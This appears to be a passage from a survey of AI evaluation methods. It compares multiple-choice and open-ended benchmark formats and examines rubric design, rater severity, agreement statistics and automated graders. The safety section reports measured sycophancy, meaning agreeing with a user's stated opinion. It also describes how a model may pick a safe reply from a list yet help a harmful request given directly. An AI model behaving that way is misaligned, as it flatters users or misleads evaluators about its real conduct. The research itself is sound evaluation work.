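For questions about images, agreement between the formats varied widely by benchmark. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) ranked seven models in both formats and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. It was 0.67 on V\*Bench, 0.52 on HRBench-4K and only 0.09 on A-OKVQA. This means about 18, 16 and 11 of the 21 pairs kept their order, respectively,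 while chance alone would give 10 or 11. These estimates are rough, since τ has a standard deviation of 0.32 for two unrelated rankings of seven models.

The multiple-choice rankings also changed with the formatting of the options. Rosenthal and colleagues wrote the options in 48 equivalent ways, for instance with "A." or "(a)" as the label, and controlled for their order. On A-OKVQA, one model moved from second-lowest to first, and its accuracy changed by nearly 50 points. Some models' software merges the bracket and the letter into one unit, so the letter never appears separately in the input, and several of those models did much worse with such labels. The very low agreement on A-OKVQA may therefore reflect labels more than image understanding. That explanation works less well for HRBench-4K, where the multiple-choice rankings were the most stable but τ was still only 0.52. A language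 model graded the open answers, and the researchers did not systematically check its accuracy.

### The same questions about long recordings

Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *LongAudioSpan*, compared the formats question by question. They wrote 1,080 questions about recordings lasting from 10 minutes to more than two hours, and asked each one both with four options and in open form. Language models graded the open answers against a list of criteria, with partial credit. The five proprietary models scored as follows:

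| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 74.6% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash | 68.1% | 42.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.3% | 54.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1% | 41.3% |

Among the five proprietary models, Gemini 3 Flash rose from fourth on the multiple-choice questions to first on the open-ended ones, and the other four kept their order. It was the only one of the five whose accuracy in saying when events happened did not fall as the recordings got longer. The open-ended criteria often required a model to state a time, whereas the multiple-choice questions let it choose one from a list. All five proprietary models beat all seven open-weight models in both formats, so the change of format affected the order at the top but not the large differences between models.

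To compare individual questions, Huang and colleagues counted an open answer as a pass if it scored at least 0.8 out of 1 and as a fail if it scored at most 0.2. About 39% of the cases fell in between, and the rest divided like this:

| | Open answer passes | Open answer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice right | 21% | 19% |
| Multiple choice wrong | 6% | 15% |

Models passed a question only in its multiple-choice form about three times as often as they passed it only in its open form. One question asked when the first customer testimonial begins in a ten-minute recording. All five models picked the correct time, 08:12, from four options, but none gave it without the options. Two quoted the testimonial's opening words but gave the wrong time. Another question showed the opposite pattern. All five models summarised a recording correctly in their own words, but four chose a more dramatic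 wrong option in multiple choice.

The options alone could account for roughly 14 of the 19 percentage points. GPT-5.4 got 41% right when given the questions and options but no audio. The five models failed the open form in 34% of all cases, and 41% of 34% is about 14%. This estimate assumes that the models could do as well without audio on the questions they failed, which may be harder than average.

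Huang and colleagues also compared questions that a model got right in multiple choice with ones it got wrong. If you pick one of each at random, the open-ended answer to the question it got right scores higher 65% of the time, counting ties as half. A figure of 50% would mean no relationship. They conclude that success in multiple choice is a weak proxy for real comprehension. That is fair for individual questions, but a single right-or-wrong answer is a very unreliable measurement, and the 65% isn't corrected for that. The abilities measured by the two formats could correlate strongly across systems and still give a figure like this for single questions.

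### Why results about students may not carry over to models

A correlation between formats among human test-takers may not hold for AI models. Students usually practise recognising and producing answers together, as Bennett and colleagues suggested for the computer science course, but a developer can train a model to do one without the other.

In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice items as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended questions, with three wordings of each. They counted a model as solving an item in a format if it got at least two of the three wordings right. They then trained GLM4-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on different mixtures of formats and tested it on items it had not seen in training.

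Training on multiple choice alone raised multiple-choice accuracy from 47.7% to 53.2%. Open-ended accuracy stayed at 26.6%, and the share of items solved in all four formats stayed at 12.1%. Putting a random 30% of the items into all four formats, with the same total amount of training data, raised open-ended accuracy to 30.7% and the share solved in all four to 17.0%. Putting every item into all four formats raised them to 34.2% and 19.6%, but took about twice as much data.

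The pattern was similar for Llama-3.1-8B. On BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of reasoning tasks, the effects on GLM4-9B were much smaller. Multiple-choice training lowered its open-ended accuracy from 23.4% to 22.3%, and training on all formats raised it to 24.6%. Most of the benefit may therefore be specific to questions like those in the training data.

The multiple-choice score rose by 5.5 points with no gain in open-ended accuracy. If developers can raise one score without the other, evaluators can't assume a fixed correlation between the formats. A new model may have had far more multiple-choice practice than the models in an older study. Students can practise for a format too, but the students in most of these studies came from the same school systems and had prepared in similar ways.

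There are also too few AI systems for the kind of analysis that educational researchers use. A correlation of 0.90 across 17 systems has a 95% interval from about 0.74 to 0.96, even if the systems are unrelated. If a study includes both tiny and very large models, almost any two tests will correlate strongly, because the large models do better on both. In the LongAudioSpan results, the gap between proprietary and open-weight models would raise the correlation between formats, even though a different proprietary model scores highest on each.

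### Safety and value questions

A knowledge question tests whether a model can find the answer, but a safety question is meant to predict what the model will do. In a multiple-choice test, the model might read about a user who wants help tracking a former partner and choose the best reply from a list. In an open-ended test, the model receives the request itself and its reply is graded. A model could choose the best reply from the list but still help the user when given the request, or refuse the request but choose a bad reply from the list.

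Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, describes two earlier studies that seemed to disagree about how much question format matters. *Fake Alignment* found that models scored very differently on the same safety questions depending on whether they chose from options or answered freely. It attributed the difference to mismatched generalisation, meaning that safety training in one form doesn't carry over to another. *SafetyBench* reported that understanding of safety in multiple choice correlates with safety in generated text. These findings are compatible, because models can keep roughly the same order while their scores change a lot. The correlation could also partly reflect general capability, which other research cited by Gringras found to be strongly related to safety benchmark scores.

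Gringras tested five models on 220 questions in both formats. Each model answered every question directly and also through a set-up that gave the full question to three copies of the model and combined their answers, for 4,400 responses in total. The two set-ups gave nearly the same overall results, so the table combines them. The scores are the percentage of safe or correct answers.

| Benchmark | Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
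|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated opinion) | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Removing the options lowered the MMLU score, as in most studies of knowledge, but raised the scores on sycophancy, truthfulness and bias. One possible reason, which Gringras did not test, is that a multiple-choice sycophancy question shows the model the answer that would please the user, whereas the model has to come up with its own answer to an open-ended question.

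The size of the change also depended on the model. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2's score rose only from 57.1% to 60.0%, while Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 42.1% to 75.0%. GPT-5.2 was therefore the least sycophantic model in multiple choice, and Opus was the least sycophantic in open form. The gap between them shifted by 30 points, about two and a half times its standard error if each of the 70 questions is counted only once, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the change in order.

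On BBQ, the five models scored almost the same in the open-ended format, from 97.5% to 100%, compared with 90.0% to 96.7% in multiple choice. Accuracy also rose on the 28 questions where the passage contained the answer, from 91.1% in multiple choice to 99.3% in open form. More hedging therefore can't explain the whole improvement, since it would only help on the ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that the passage doesn't say.

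These differences can't be attributed to the response format alone, because the scoring method also changed. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the open ones. A second model checked 30 of the open BBQ answers and found no sign of leniency, but this check was small, covered only one benchmark and was itself done by a model. Some MMLU questions also made little sense without their options. When Gringras removed three that referred to the options, the gap for direct answers shrank from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

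A change of format can also happen inside a deployed system. Gringras tested six models with several scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's calls and combine their results. One scaffold split each question into parts, sent the parts to separate copies of the model, and had a final call choose the answer. The final call saw the answer options, but the copies rarely did. This scaffold lowered the combined safety score by 7.3 points. In a follow-up with 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions, Gringras gave every copy the options, which recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four of the five models tested, but none for Llama 4. The added text also told the copies to consider the options, so seeing them may not explain the whole recovery. A tester who looked only at the final multiple-choice answers could easily have mistaken the whole loss for a change in how safely the models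 behave.

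## Rubrics and how human raters differ

Answer matching needs a reference answer that settles whether a response is right. No reference answer can do this for a paragraph of explanation, a piece of medical advice or a large program, so a rater has to judge how good the response is. How much judgment this takes depends on the rubric.

### One answer under three rubrics

Suppose a tester asks what heat, light and sound have in common and how they differ, and a system writes:

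> Heat, light and sound are all forms of energy. Light is an electromagnetic wave and can cross empty space, while sound is a vibration that needs a material to travel through. Heat is the energy stored in a hot object.

On a single overall scale from 0 to 5, a rater might give this answer a 4 because it is clear and mostly complete but leaves out temperature.

A rubric can have separate scales for several qualities, so a rater might give the same answer 4 for accuracy, 3 for completeness and 5 for clarity. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reproduces a rubric of this kind that OpenAI used for summaries of news articles. Raters scored each summary from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. A summary that said anything the article didn't mention could get at most 5 for accuracy. In school testing, *Improving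 the Information Value of Performance Items in Large Scale Assessments* (Pearson and Garavaglia, 1997) describes raters who go through each essay several times, judging the whole essay for a different quality each time.

The third design is a weighted list of yes-or-no criteria, some of which can subtract points:

| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names energy as the common term | +5 | Yes |
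| Describes light as electromagnetic | +2 | Yes |
| Describes sound as a vibration travelling through a material | +2 | Yes |
| Connects heat with a difference in temperature | +3 | No |
| Makes a false statement about physics | −4 | Disputable |

The score is the number of points earned divided by the sum of the positive points, here 9/12, or 75%. But a rater who follows the stricter textbook definition of heat would call the last sentence false, which would lower the score to 5/12, or 42%. The list shows where the two raters disagree, but their scores still differ by 33 percentage points.

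### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies this third design to health questions. It consists of 5,000 conversations, most of them written by language models. Doctors wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 262 doctors and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. The doctors came from 60 countries and 26 specialties (*Medmarks*, 2026). Part of the benchmark uses 34 standard criteria that several doctors validated. These cover critical behaviour, such as sending someone to emergency care when necessary.

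A language model decides whether each response meets each criterion. The benchmark then averages the scores of the conversations, so a conversation with 30 criteria counts as much as one with five. A harmful response can score below zero. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) lets the conversation's score stay negative, while the pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) raises it to zero. If a system gets 90% on one conversation and −50% on another, its average is 20% under the first rule and 45% under the second.

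*GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because people set its point values without a transparent reason for valuing one element over another. The content of the criteria seems better supported. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) compared the 1,135 criteria of a related benchmark, HealthBench Professional, with clinical guidelines. The guidelines supported 881 criteria and contradicted 28, and another 150 covered non-medical matters such as formatting. A language model made most of these comparisons, with manual checks.

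Doctors often disagree about whether a response meets a criterion, even one that other doctors have validated. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 doctors using the 34 standard criteria. Nearly every case had two doctors, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The doctors said yes 77% of the time, so two who answered at random at that rate would agree on 0.77² + 0.23², or 65%, of cases. Allowing for chance, the doctors' agreement was only about (0.775 − 0.65) / 0.35 = 0.36, where 1 is perfect.

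### PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses criteria to score a much larger task, in which an AI system has to replicate the experiments of a machine-learning paper from scratch. Each of the 20 papers has a rubric in the form of a tree. The top requirement is that the system has reproduced the paper's core contributions. The rubric writers divided this into smaller requirements, and kept dividing them until they thought an expert could check each one in less than 15 minutes. The rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria in total. Some are about whether the system has written the right code, some about whether the code has run, and some about whether the results match the paper.

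Two research engineers drafted each rubric, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's original authors then corrected and approved it. The work took many tens of hours per paper. The writers weighted each requirement by its importance relative to the others on the same branch, and a branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it.

Without the tree, the score would depend heavily on how finely the writers had divided each part. The largest rubric has 1,963 criteria, of which 1,815 check that code has run and 22 check that results match. If every criterion counted equally, running the code would make up 92% of the score and matching the results 1%. Weights on the branches let the writers correct this, but the writers still have to choose the weights. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that other versions of their rubrics would be "no less valid".

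To test automated graders, they marked five replications by hand and treated those marks as correct. If a model's mark differed from the hand mark, either could therefore be wrong. We can't tell from the results how often a second expert would have disagreed with the first.

### What yes-or-no criteria gain and what they leave

Raters can agree closely on narrow questions, which leave less room for interpretation than "How good is this answer?" In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark based on Brazilian university entrance exams, two reviewers made the same decision on 94.5% of 200 criteria, with a kappa of 0.82.

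Agreement between human raters can be low. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) examined human ratings of students' written answers to tasks that required online research. Agreement was acceptable on only 5 of 31 criteria in economics and 32 of 72 in medicine. The raters agreed better on the overall score, partly because a rater who is too strict on one criterion and too generous on another can still reach the same total as other raters. Raters may also form an opinion of the whole answer before scoring the criteria, then choose scores that fit it.

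Some raters skip the criteria. *Autorubric* (2026) describes exam data in which 13 students received all nine marks for a question even though the teaching assistants had marked every criterion as unmet. On the same question, the assistants adjusted the total by one or two points for 51 of 298 answers. A model trained on the decisions for each criterion would learn that 13 answers with full marks had met none of the criteria.

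Even when raters judge every criterion correctly, badly chosen weights can rank responses in the wrong order. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives an example in which all criteria have equal weight, so a heading and a friendly closing lift a response that names the wrong capital of France above one that names Paris. In another example, three criteria overlap, so a response gets credit three times for the same recommendation.

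*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) treats weights as claims about how important each criterion is, which a tester can compare with the opinions of an expert panel. One of its checks measures how much of the score a response keeps if it fails one essential criterion and meets all the others. In the example about heat, light and sound, a response that never mentions energy could still score 7/12, or 58%. With equal weights on the four positive criteria, it could score 75%. If the panel considers energy essential, both scores are probably too high.

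Zheng and colleagues gave each of their 2,500 Chinese medical cases 30 equally weighted criteria. They worried that a response might collect scattered points while missing something important, so one of their two main scores gives no credit to a response that meets fewer than ten. They chose ten because doctors' answers to 285 of the cases met an average of 10.2 criteria, or 34%. The 11 AI systems met between 40% and 52%, although a language model graded their responses while doctors graded the doctors' answers. A long list of criteria may favour a response that covers everything over the shorter advice a good doctor would give. The threshold also treats all criteria alike, so a response that meets 20 minor ones but misses a dangerous drug interaction still gets credit.

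A list of 30 criteria also provides fewer than 30 separate pieces of information, because good responses tend to meet many of them and bad ones few. The tester wants to measure that common tendency. Correlation between criteria becomes a problem when it remains even among equally good responses, which violates local independence. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) estimates that overall quality explained 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of criteria in its data. The rest may come from overlapping criteria or from raters who let one judgment influence another. If ten criteria correlate at 0.3 among equally good responses, they reduce random error only as much as 2.7 independent criteria would (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3)).

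Chen and colleagues designed CalibratedRubric to select criteria that graders apply consistently and that separate the systems well. An earlier method kept a criterion only if all graders agreed on every system, which can discard nearly all the criteria. If three graders each make independent mistakes 5% of the time, they agree on one system's response with a probability of 0.95³ + 0.05³ = 0.8575, and on all 15 systems in a comparison only about 10% of the time (0.8575¹⁵), even if the criterion is perfectly clear.

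CalibratedRubric instead gives each criterion a score of

(1 + number of responses on which all graders agree) / (2 + number of responses).

A criterion with agreement on 14 of 18 responses gets 15/20 = 0.75, and the tester keeps it if that exceeds a chosen threshold. On JudgmentBench, one of the test sets, this filter raised the graders' agreement with human labels from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743. On one set of financial tasks, using item response theory to choose the most informative criteria reduced the number needed to reach a target correlation from 131 to 49. The graders were language models. Chen and colleagues point out that consistent application doesn't guarantee that an expert would endorse a criterion. For example, a criterion that counts headings would easily pass the filter because graders can apply it consistently.

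### Severity, central tendency, halo and drift

Some differences between raters are random, but others follow a pattern. *Severity* is a rater's tendency to score lower than other raters on the same answers. Here rater B is exactly one point more severe than rater A:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rater B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

*Central tendency* is the habit of staying near the middle of the scale. Rater C has the same average as rater A but makes the answers look more alike than they are:

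| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rater C | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

*Halo* is the tendency to let one overall impression colour the marks for separate qualities. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* gives the example of an examiner whose opinion of a medical student's communication influences the marks for everything else. Rater D's averages for the two answers below are the same as rater A's, but D's marks conceal that the first answer is incomplete:

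| | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, rater A | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| First answer, rater D | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second answer, rater A | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Second answer, rater D | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Halo is hard to prove because real qualities are also correlated. The four scales in OpenAI's summary ratings were strongly correlated, with an average internal consistency of 0.85 out of a maximum of 1. Either good summaries tend to be good in every respect, or the raters formed one overall impression and based all four ratings on it. Reliability calculated from the four scales would be high in both cases.

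*Drift* is a change in a rater's standard over time. Rater E marked the same four answers at the start and at the end of a project:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Last week | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

If the rater had marked one system's answers in the first week and another's in the last, the second system would have been at a disadvantage. Mixing the systems' answers in random order spreads the disadvantage evenly.

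### What agreement statistics can detect

Raters A and B have a correlation of 1, because a constant difference between their marks doesn't affect correlation. Cohen's kappa counts only identical marks as agreement. A and B never give the same mark, while pairing their marks at random would produce a match 16% of the time, so their kappa is (0 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16) = −0.19.

Plain kappa treats a one-point difference as no better than a five-point one. Quadratic weighted kappa, a common measure for essays, penalises each difference by its square:

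weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference) / (average squared difference if the marks were paired at random).

The average squared difference between A's and B's scores is 1. If their scores were paired at random, it would be 5, which is the two variances (2 + 2) plus the squared difference between their average scores (1). Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. Many researchers would accept that as good agreement, although B marked every answer one point lower than A did.

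| Raters | Correlation | Kappa | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (severity) | 1.00 | −0.19 | 0.80 |
| A and C (central tendency) | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.67 |

Both versions of kappa fall when one rater is more severe than the other, but a low kappa doesn't show that severity is the cause. Comparing the raters' average marks would show the difference in severity, and comparing the spread of their marks would show central tendency. A mistake that both raters make can't be found from any of these figures.

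Kappa can also be very low despite high agreement when almost every answer gets the same mark. If two raters each pass 97 of 100 answers but fail different ones, they agree on 94% and have a kappa of −0.03. With the same 94% agreement and half the answers passing, kappa would be 0.88. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two people rated a model's analyses of court decisions from 1 to 5 and gave most of them the same high mark. On every scale, their marks were within a point of each other at least 89% of the time, but the researchers considered kappa too unstable to interpret by itself. A different coefficient can solve the numerical problem, but when nearly every answer gets a 5, there is little evidence that the raters could recognise a bad one.

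Raters can also agree closely on a scale that works badly. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, found an item on which automated raters had an agreement coefficient of 0.758 (1 is perfect), even though the thresholds between its response categories were out of order.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model estimates severity directly. It extends the partial-credit model with a term for the rater:

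ln(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ.

Here θ is the ability of the system or the quality of the answer, δ is the difficulty of the item or criterion, ρ is the rater's severity, and τₖ is the threshold for moving from score k − 1 to score k, all in logits. Each additional logit of severity multiplies the odds of score k rather than k − 1 by 1/e, or about 0.37, at every step of the scale.

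With right-or-wrong scoring there is only one step, and the formula becomes

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ − ρ)).

If a system's ability is 0.5 logits above an item's difficulty, a rater of average severity (ρ = 0) passes its answer with a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.5) = 62%. For a rater 1 logit more severe, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^0.5) = 38%. For a system 3 logits above the difficulty, the same difference in severity lowers the probability only from 95% to 88%. Adding a fixed number of points to a severe rater's scores would therefore correct some systems too much and others too little.

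On a scale from 0 to 3 with thresholds at −1, 0 and 1, the average rater would give the first system a mean mark of 1.88, and the severe rater would give it 1.12. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also let each rater have their own thresholds. A rater who avoids the extremes has widely spaced thresholds, because an answer has to be very good or very bad to leave the middle categories. Estimating the extra thresholds requires more data, as with any graded scale.

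The model can separate severity from ability only if the raters have some answers in common. Suppose rater F marks only system 1 and passes 70% of its answers, while rater G marks only system 2 and passes 40%. On the logit scale, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3) − ln(0.4/0.6) = 1.25. System 1 may be 1.25 logits better, or G may be 1.25 logits more severe. Any mixture of the two fits equally well, however many answers are marked this way, because the formula contains only the difference θ − ρ.

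Suppose both raters also mark one common set of answers, of which F passes 62% and G passes 38%. Because the answers are the same, the gap must come from the raters, with G about 1 logit more severe. That leaves roughly 0.25 logits for the difference between the systems, if all answers are treated as equally difficult. Raters don't all have to mark the same answers. If F shares some with G, and G shares others with a third rater, all three can be compared, although errors accumulate with each indirect comparison. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five raters per answer, with overlap across the whole design.

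Describing each rater's severity with one number is still a simplification, because a rater may be severe only about long answers or only about one system. A tester has to look for such patterns in the differences between the marks the model predicts and the actual marks.

### How much trained raters differ

Medical examiners call severe colleagues hawks and lenient ones doves. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, applied the many-facet model to a British clinical exam for doctors. Two examiners independently marked each candidate on seven tasks, which gave 142,030 marks from 1,259 examiners for 10,145 candidates. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* reports that differences in severity accounted for 12% of the variation in this exam, and that examiners varied more than tasks did. The review also describes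 a communication exam in which severity accounted for 44% of the variation and students' ability for only 10.3%. In an older British exam, 46.3% of the candidates who met one hawk passed, compared with 66.0% of the others.

Large testing organisations can get much more consistent ratings. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found that two trained raters of a public collection of school essays differed in severity by about 1% of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish cite research that found few large rater effects in testing companies' big pools of experienced raters. They warn that AI projects often hire smaller, less trained groups for temporary work, so a few unusual raters can have more influence. Subject expertise isn't enough to make ratings reliable either. Hardy, in *All that Glitters*, found very low reliability in experts' ratings of classroom teaching.

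The doctors who judged HealthBench responses seem to fall between these cases. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments to differences between doctors, compared with 15.8% to differences between criteria. The other 81.8% depends on the particular case or is random. But the 2.4% is a share of the variation in single yes-or-no judgments, which are very noisy, and it corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points (a variance of 0.0043). A doctor one standard deviation more severe than average would pass about 69% of responses instead of 76%. If that doctor marked one system and a doctor one standard deviation more lenient than average marked an equally good one, the systems' scores would differ by 13 points. When many doctors share the marking of every system, these differences mostly average out. Accordingly, removing the judgments of the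 seven most unusual doctors changed the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

### Correcting the ratings of news summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the many-facet model to OpenAI's summary ratings. Fifteen raters had marked summaries of 639 news articles. The summaries came from 19 sources, including language models, human writers, and a simple method that copies the first three sentences of the article. Where two raters had marked the same summary, weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. The two raters gave identical marks for accuracy 68.5% of the time, and the researchers attribute the low kappa values partly to heavy use of the top mark. Three raters were consistently lenient and three tended to be severe. One of the severe raters, number 10, also kept unusually close to the middle of the scale.

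The correction changed the order at the top. By average mark, the best language model was T5, trained on example summaries, and the best model trained with human feedback was third. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked first and second, ahead of T5 and the human-written summaries. The explanation given is that severe raters, including number 10, had marked the model that moved into first place. The weakest models stayed near the bottom under every method.

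The new order is open to doubt. Most raters marked all 19 summaries of an article, so a severe rater would have lowered all 19 scores, and severity alone shouldn't change the order much. Part of the change also appeared before any correction for raters, when an ordinary partial-credit model moved the best feedback-trained model from third to second. In addition, the researchers fitted the many-facet model separately to each of the 19 sources, because the data couldn't support a joint version. Separate fits don't automatically share a zero point, so comparing the resulting abilities is risky. The researchers call the study a proof of concept. It shows convincingly that some raters had unusual habits, but the corrected ranking needs confirmation from a joint model.

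### When raters disagree for good reasons

Raters can have good reasons to differ, although correcting for severity treats their differences as a nuisance. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that rating criteria often allow several valid interpretations, so the same answer can reasonably receive different ratings. For example, "Heat is the energy stored in a hot object" is acceptable in everyday language but wrong according to many textbooks. If six raters accept it and four don't, a majority vote records it as acceptable and discards the four objections. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) instead treats each rating as a random draw from the responses that people would give to that item, so the 60/40 split becomes part of the result.

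The many-facet model can accommodate some of this because it doesn't assume that raters agree. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) points out that raters of very different severity should give the same comment different marks. The model does assume that each rater applies their own standard consistently. Correcting for severity then removes the effect of which rater happened to mark which system, which is unfair to the systems even if the strict and lenient standards are equally defensible.

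Adjusting scores for each rater's severity works for differences in strictness, but not for disagreements about which answers are better. If half the doctors rating a set of answers prefer cautious advice and the other half prefer direct advice, a single severity estimate for each doctor can't represent their views, and the estimated quality of an answer is a compromise between them. A tester who finds such a split should report the two groups separately, or decide openly which standard the rubric should apply.

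In HealthBench, some of the disagreement seems avoidable. A separate group of doctors had classified the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Borgohain and Mariathas found that doctors disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Adding the missing details should therefore reduce disagreement more than trying to settle open medical questions. However, this classification explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No doctor judged the same case twice, so it is unclear how much of the rest comes from lasting differences of opinion and how much from doctors who would have answered differently on another day.

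## How automated graders differ from human raters and from each other

Language models that grade answers can be severe, keep to the middle of the scale or show halo effects, just as human raters can, and the many-facet model measures these effects in the same way for both. Language models are easier to study because a tester can have each one mark every answer several times. Human raters usually mark only some of the answers, so researchers have to infer severity from the answers that raters have in common.

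### Twelve models marking the same essays

Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit tested automated graders on 2,377 student essays, with the hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen each marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times. They scored each essay from 0 to 200, in steps of 40, on each of five competencies, for a maximum total of 1,000. Eleven of the models also marked 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained raters had marked every essay.

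The table shows how five of the models scored the Portuguese essays. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference from the human mark. The last column shows the error that remains after removing the average difference, √(error² − difference²).

| Model | Average difference from human marks | Correlation with human marks | Typical error | Typical error without the average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
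| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 | 181 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 | 166 | 157 |
| Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 | 158 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 216 | 157 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 | 153 |

Llama 3.3 70B and Sonnet 4.6 correlated almost equally well with the human marks, but their average marks differed by 219 points. That is about 44 points per competency, more than a full step on the scale. All twelve correlations lay between 0.47 and 0.56, and they do not show how severely each grader marks. Sonnet 4.6 has the largest error in the table before the average difference is subtracted and the smallest afterwards, so a tester can correct most of its disadvantage.

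The human marks came from websites that correct practice essays, with one set of marks per essay and no information on who gave them. This makes it uncertain how strict the models were compared with a trained rater, but it doesn't affect the 219-point difference between the models. The English essays provide a better human standard. All eleven models were stricter than the two trained raters on all four sets of essays, and the strictest and most lenient models differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, compared with about 1% for the two raters. The range among eleven graders tends to be wider than the range between two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations and found that the models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters'.

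The correlations are modest partly because human raters also disagree with each other. On the English essays, the best model's correlation with one trained rater ranged from 0.51 to 0.69 across the four sets, while a second trained rater's correlation with the first ranged from 0.62 to 0.77. On one set, the best model correlated more strongly with the first rater than the second rater did.

Severity also depended on the rubric's wording. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubric, the models' order from lenient to strict stayed nearly the same in Portuguese (Kendall's τ of 0.89) but changed more in English (0.56), so a model that is strict under one wording may be fairly average under another.

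A single figure for severity can hide differences in how a grader treats weak and strong essays. On average, the models scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below them. Part of this gap arises because an essay that a person happened to mark too low is more likely to land in the weakest fifth, and any second rater will tend to mark it higher. Sunkavalli therefore sorted the English essays by the first trained rater's marks and compared the models with the second rater. The models still compressed the scale on two of the four sets, but not on the third, and they stretched it on the fourth, which contained long stories. When a grader compresses the scale, the same correction won't suit every essay.

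### Why the halo result reversed

Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation that remains between a rater's marks for different qualities after the many-facet model has allowed for the essay's overall quality and the rater's severity. The automated graders averaged 0.26 on the five Portuguese competencies. The human benchmark was 0.15, based on trained raters who had marked separate traits on two of the English sets. The difference just exceeded the 0.10 margin Sunkavalli had set in advance, which suggested that automated graders show more halo than people.

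This compared models on one test with people on another, and two competencies in the Portuguese rubric may be more closely related than two traits in the English one. Sunkavalli then had the models mark the English traits too and analysed all the raters together. On the first set, the typical model had a halo of 0.19, while the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On the second, the typical model had 0.37 and the human raters had 0.53 and 0.59. On each set, no model had a higher halo than the more affected human rater.

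The second comparison may overstate the human raters' halo, which was between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed the same marks without the models. A likely reason is that, with eleven models and only two people, the models' marks have more influence on the analysis's estimate of how good an essay is. If a person marks an essay higher overall than the models do, all of that person's marks for it lie above the prediction, and the analysis counts this as halo even if the person judged each trait separately. Sunkavalli ran this check only after seeing the first result, and treats the question of who shows more halo as open.

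There is better evidence that requesting only one competency mark per call reduces halo. When six of the cheaper models marked this way, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six showed a decrease.
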